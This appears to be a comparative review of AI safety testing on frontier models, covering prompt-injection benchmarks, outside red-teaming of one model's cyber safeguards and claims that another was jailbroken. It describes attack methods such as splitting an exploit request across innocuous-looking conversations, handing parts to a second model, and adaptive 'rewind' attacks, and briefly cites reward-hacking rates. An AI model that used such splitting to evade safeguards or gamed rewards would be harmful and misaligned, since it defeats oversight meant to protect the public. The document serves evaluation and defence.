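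In the enlarged September version, Opus 5's score rose to 4.8%, and Fable 5 scored 6.5%, two and a half times Mythos 5's July score. The similar increases suggest that the test got harder, although Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had different safeguards. Gemini 3.7 Flash's 9.2% in September is therefore not comparable with Muse Spark's 16.5% in July.

In December, Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks. Google's new models resisted prompt injection best. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, did worst, at 94.3%.

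Claude models therefore scored worse than 2.5% in December, although Fable 5.1 had scored 1.0% in September. Newer Claude models may be weaker, or the test may have changed, because Gray Swan updates its benchmarks as it runs new competitions. Zico Kolter, the company's co-founder, warned that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. Attack collections from early 2026 may contain few of these, so testers who reuse them should add recent examples.

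The small gaps between the top models shouldn't decide a purchase, but the gap between 2.3% and 94.3% is far too large to be noise. That gap matters most to companies that run an open-weight model on their own machines, since they must supply any safeguards the model lacks.

A model's results on one benchmark are also weak evidence of how it will do on another. GPT-6.2 Astra had the tracker's lowest rate of reward hacking (exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task), at 0.8%, but this is no evidence that it would ignore a malicious invoice.

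Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also tests models for Anthropic before release and is developing benchmarks with Nvidia, so it has commercial ties to companies it ranks. Nvidia ranked last, which suggests that such ties don't guarantee a good score.

### Outside attacks on Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards

Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic hired outside testers to try to get forbidden hacking help from it. The user is the attacker in these tests, so a good score on prompt injection doesn't show that the model would resist this kind of attack.

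One contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours red-teaming and sent more than 6,500 requests. In a sealed test environment, each task was to reproduce an exploit (working attack code) for a publicly documented flaw. The testers never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and they found no universal jailbreak.

The testers reported 11 possible breaks across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and set one aside because Fable 5.1 had found and patched the flaw, which Anthropic's policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had split the job into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and had never revealed the target or the overall aim to the model. When they stated the aim, the safeguards blocked the request.

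Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers obtained one with the help of a second, less capable model. In three of these, the second model assembled the exploit from general material that Fable 5.1 had written. In the fourth, which involved Log4Shell, Fable 5.1 wrote several components in separate conversations and ran the script that combined them, while the second model wrote the part that aimed the attack at its target.

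Whether these four cases count as failures depends on what the safeguards are meant to prevent. Anthropic argues that each request was allowed, that the second model supplied the critical steps, and that weaker models could probably do as well without Fable 5.1. If so, the capability gain on its severity scale would be close to zero. The claim about weaker models is only an expectation, but a tester could check it by giving the weaker model the same four tasks alone, with the same amount of human help. If it failed, Fable 5.1 would have contributed something the attacker needed.

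The cases also show that a classifier screening one conversation at a time has little to detect when no single conversation contains the harmful purpose. To catch this kind of attack, operators have to compare requests across an account's conversations, though an attacker could still spread the requests over several accounts.

Two other outside tests had similar results. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts and obtained nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan used Shade to test 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions, whose answers have both legitimate and harmful uses. Two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones produced useful information. By the 3/n rule, zero successes out of 100 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3% on similar questions.

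In a separate exercise, Shade received 24 code files, each with a known vulnerability. It got Fable 5.1 to identify the flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, but it did not get any working exploits. Anthropic's policy allows both kinds of help, but a tester with a stricter policy could have reported the same transcripts as successful attacks.

Anthropic's own automated test, rewind-attacker, gives the attacker more freedom. An attacking model without safety training may call Fable 5.1 up to 400 times. It can detect when a request is blocked and return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else, much as a person can edit an old message. Software then checks in a sealed environment whether the attack worked, for example whether files were encrypted, so no judge has to interpret the reply. Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as Fable 5.

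These results are good evidence that a skilled person with a couple of working weeks would struggle to get a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. They are weaker evidence about a patient attacker with several months. Anthropic also chose the contractors and published its own account of their findings. It says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which does not rule out less serious ones.

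### The claims that Fable 5 was jailbroken

Public claims about the previous model, Fable 5, sounded much more alarming. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026. *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents*, from the newsletter alphasignalai, reports that within about a day the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator posted what he described as the model's full system prompt. The next day he posted screenshots that showed Fable 5 complying with high-risk requests.

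A leaked system prompt may help an attacker plan, but it doesn't mean that the model will give dangerous answers. If a screenshot is genuine and the answer it shows is harmful, it disproves any claim that the safeguards always work, however many other attacks failed.

However, screenshots don't show how many attempts failed first, whether the instructions would work, or whether the technique works on other requests. They may not even show which model replied, because Fable 5 passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8. In the September injection benchmark, older models answered 60% of the runs credited to Fable 5. A full transcript with the model's identifier would show which model replied, and a developer could then try to reproduce the attack.

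Anthropic's public bug bounty had received about 100,000 attempts by 5 June, four days before the launch. Jailbreak bounties usually pay for universal jailbreaks, so they reveal little about individual harmful answers. Pliny's screenshots could therefore be accurate even if the bounty turned up little.

In July, a later outside test by the safety organisation FAR.AI measured what it would cost to jailbreak four leading models reliably. All four were tested under identical conditions on chemical, biological and cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and that the testers found no universal jailbreak for either model that would cost less than about $14,000. The testers did break the other two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. The cost of a jailbreak differed more than a hundredfold between the most and least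 secure models.

The $14,000 is a lower limit on the price, since the testers did not succeed at that cost. It is less than half the $35,000 that Anthropic's jailbreak bounty offers, and a criminal group could easily afford it. The figure is most useful for comparing models and will go out of date as attack tools improve.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), published a week after the launch, tested four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Three model judges rechecked every apparent success and decided by majority vote. Both models resisted most attacks. Attacks that disguised the request in a fixed way almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies.

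In cipher tests, Anthropic's deployed classifier easily stopped Base64 and Morse code. One adaptive campaign ran only at partial scale against Fable 5, so its result is a lower bound. A majority vote helps only if the judges make different mistakes, and three language models may all misread confident nonsense in the same way.

The strongest evidence that someone got past Fable 5's safeguards is the technique found by Amazon's researchers, because Anthropic confirmed it and trained a new classifier to block it. Public claims would be more useful if developers confirmed them too. A jailbreaker can keep the prompt private and still publish the date, the product, the number of tries and the developer's response.

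### Fable 5.2, GPT-6 and Gemini 4

The Fable 5.1 results are already for an older model, since Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Help Net Security reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2's classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's, with blocks down about 60% in cybersecurity and about 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

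Both statements can be true if most of the blocks that no longer occur were false alarms, but the number of blocks can't show whether they were. To find out, a tester would need to send the same harmful and harmless requests to both versions and compare the block rates for each type. Fewer blocks also mean fewer requests diverted to Opus 4.8, which still answers blocked cybersecurity requests. This could make Fable 5.2 agents harder to hijack, because the browser attacks often succeeded after a diversion.

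In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi reviewed the system card and saw noticeable slippage on some measures of harmlessness. He was not worried, because most scores were still very high and he suspected that the grading rules were often wrong. The UK AI Security Institute and two other outside organisations tested the underlying model before release. A buyer should ask what they found about the safeguards, since being tested does not mean that a model did well.

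OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement partly to new training techniques and says it also holds over longer series of actions.

OpenAI's 91.5% can't be compared with Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.1, which refused 90.3% of malicious requests as a coding agent. Anthropic sent 61 openly malicious prompts ten times each, without its extra safeguards, while OpenAI used requests designed to get past refusals. Conley and Chang warn more generally about scores from single prompts, which earlier analyses link to growing capability rather than real progress in safety.

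GPT-6 Astra's result may not hold for GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. An update can weaken a model's resistance to jailbreaks even when it improves everything else, so a buyer needs results for the exact version on offer. If a developer reports that resistance fell and was then repaired, a buyer needs results from the same test before the update, after it and after the repair.

OpenAI says its safeguards are now better at using context from several conversations, which is necessary for detecting a harmful task divided between them. It also treats accounts it considers higher risk more cautiously, so an account that has sent hundreds of harmful requests may face stricter safeguards than a new attacker would. Testers should repeat their successful and failed attacks from a fresh account, if their permission allows it, and report the results from both accounts.

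OpenAI's most detailed prompt-injection figures are for GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. When the instructions were hidden in content that agents processed, attacks succeeded an average of 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Sol's failure rate was about 75 times higher on hidden instructions than on direct attacks, so the 0.05% figure is a poor guide to the risk from documents such as supplier invoices.

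Sol's 3.77% is also much lower than its 20.0% on Gray Swan's July benchmark. That benchmark allows 15 attempts and uses different attacks, so both figures could be correct.

OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and that users can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Testers therefore need to record which model answered, as they do with Claude.

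Gemini 4's strongest published result comes from Gray Swan's tracker. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon, updated on 13 October 2026, but none for Carbon, which came second on injections. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed FAR.AI's jailbreak test, but this is consistent with Gemini 4's good injection scores, because Gemini 4 is newer and a model that ignores a stranger's hidden instruction may still obey a harmful request from its own user. The tracker also shows that models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, so a jailbreak test of Gemini 4 should include long conversations.

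### What each developer publishes on the four weaknesses

Fable 5.1's system card is more than 200 pages long, but it has no section on cross-tenant leakage or long-term memory. This is partly because a system card describes a model, while customers' data usually leaks through the software around it, and memory works differently in each product. A buyer who relies on the card will still learn nothing about two of the four weaknesses, and the card doesn't break down its cyber tests by encoding or language.

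Outside researchers have filled some of the gaps with cache audits, cipher studies and memory benchmarks, mostly on older models. In the table, "unchecked" means the developer may have published a result, so buyers should check the current card before treating the cell as a gap.

| Weakness | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-tenant leakage | Gap: no section in the Fable 5.1 card. Fable 5.2 card unchecked. Outside tests found shared caches behind relays | GPT-6.2 card unchecked. Outside tests found shared caches behind relays and a channel between ChatGPT accounts, since closed | Gemini 4 Argon card unchecked. Documentation separates caches by project |
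| Encoded attacks | Gap: no separate figure in the Fable 5.1 card. Company researchers tested ciphers on models up to Opus 4.6, and outsiders tested fixed disguises on Fable 5 | One overall cyber jailbreak figure for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 card unchecked | Gemini 4 Argon card unchecked |
| Attacks in other languages | One pooled figure for seven languages on Fable 5.1, with no results by language. Fable 5.2 card unchecked | GPT-6.2 card unchecked. Outside tests cover GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini | Gemini 4 Argon card unchecked. Outside tests cover Gemini 2.0 Flash |
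| Planted instructions in memory | Gap: no section in the Fable 5.1 card. Fable 5.2 card unchecked. Outside tests cover Sonnet 4.6 and the live Claude product | GPT-6.2 card unchecked. Outside tests cover GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-Luna and the live ChatGPT product | Gemini 4 Argon card unchecked. Outside tests cover Gemini 3.1 Pro |
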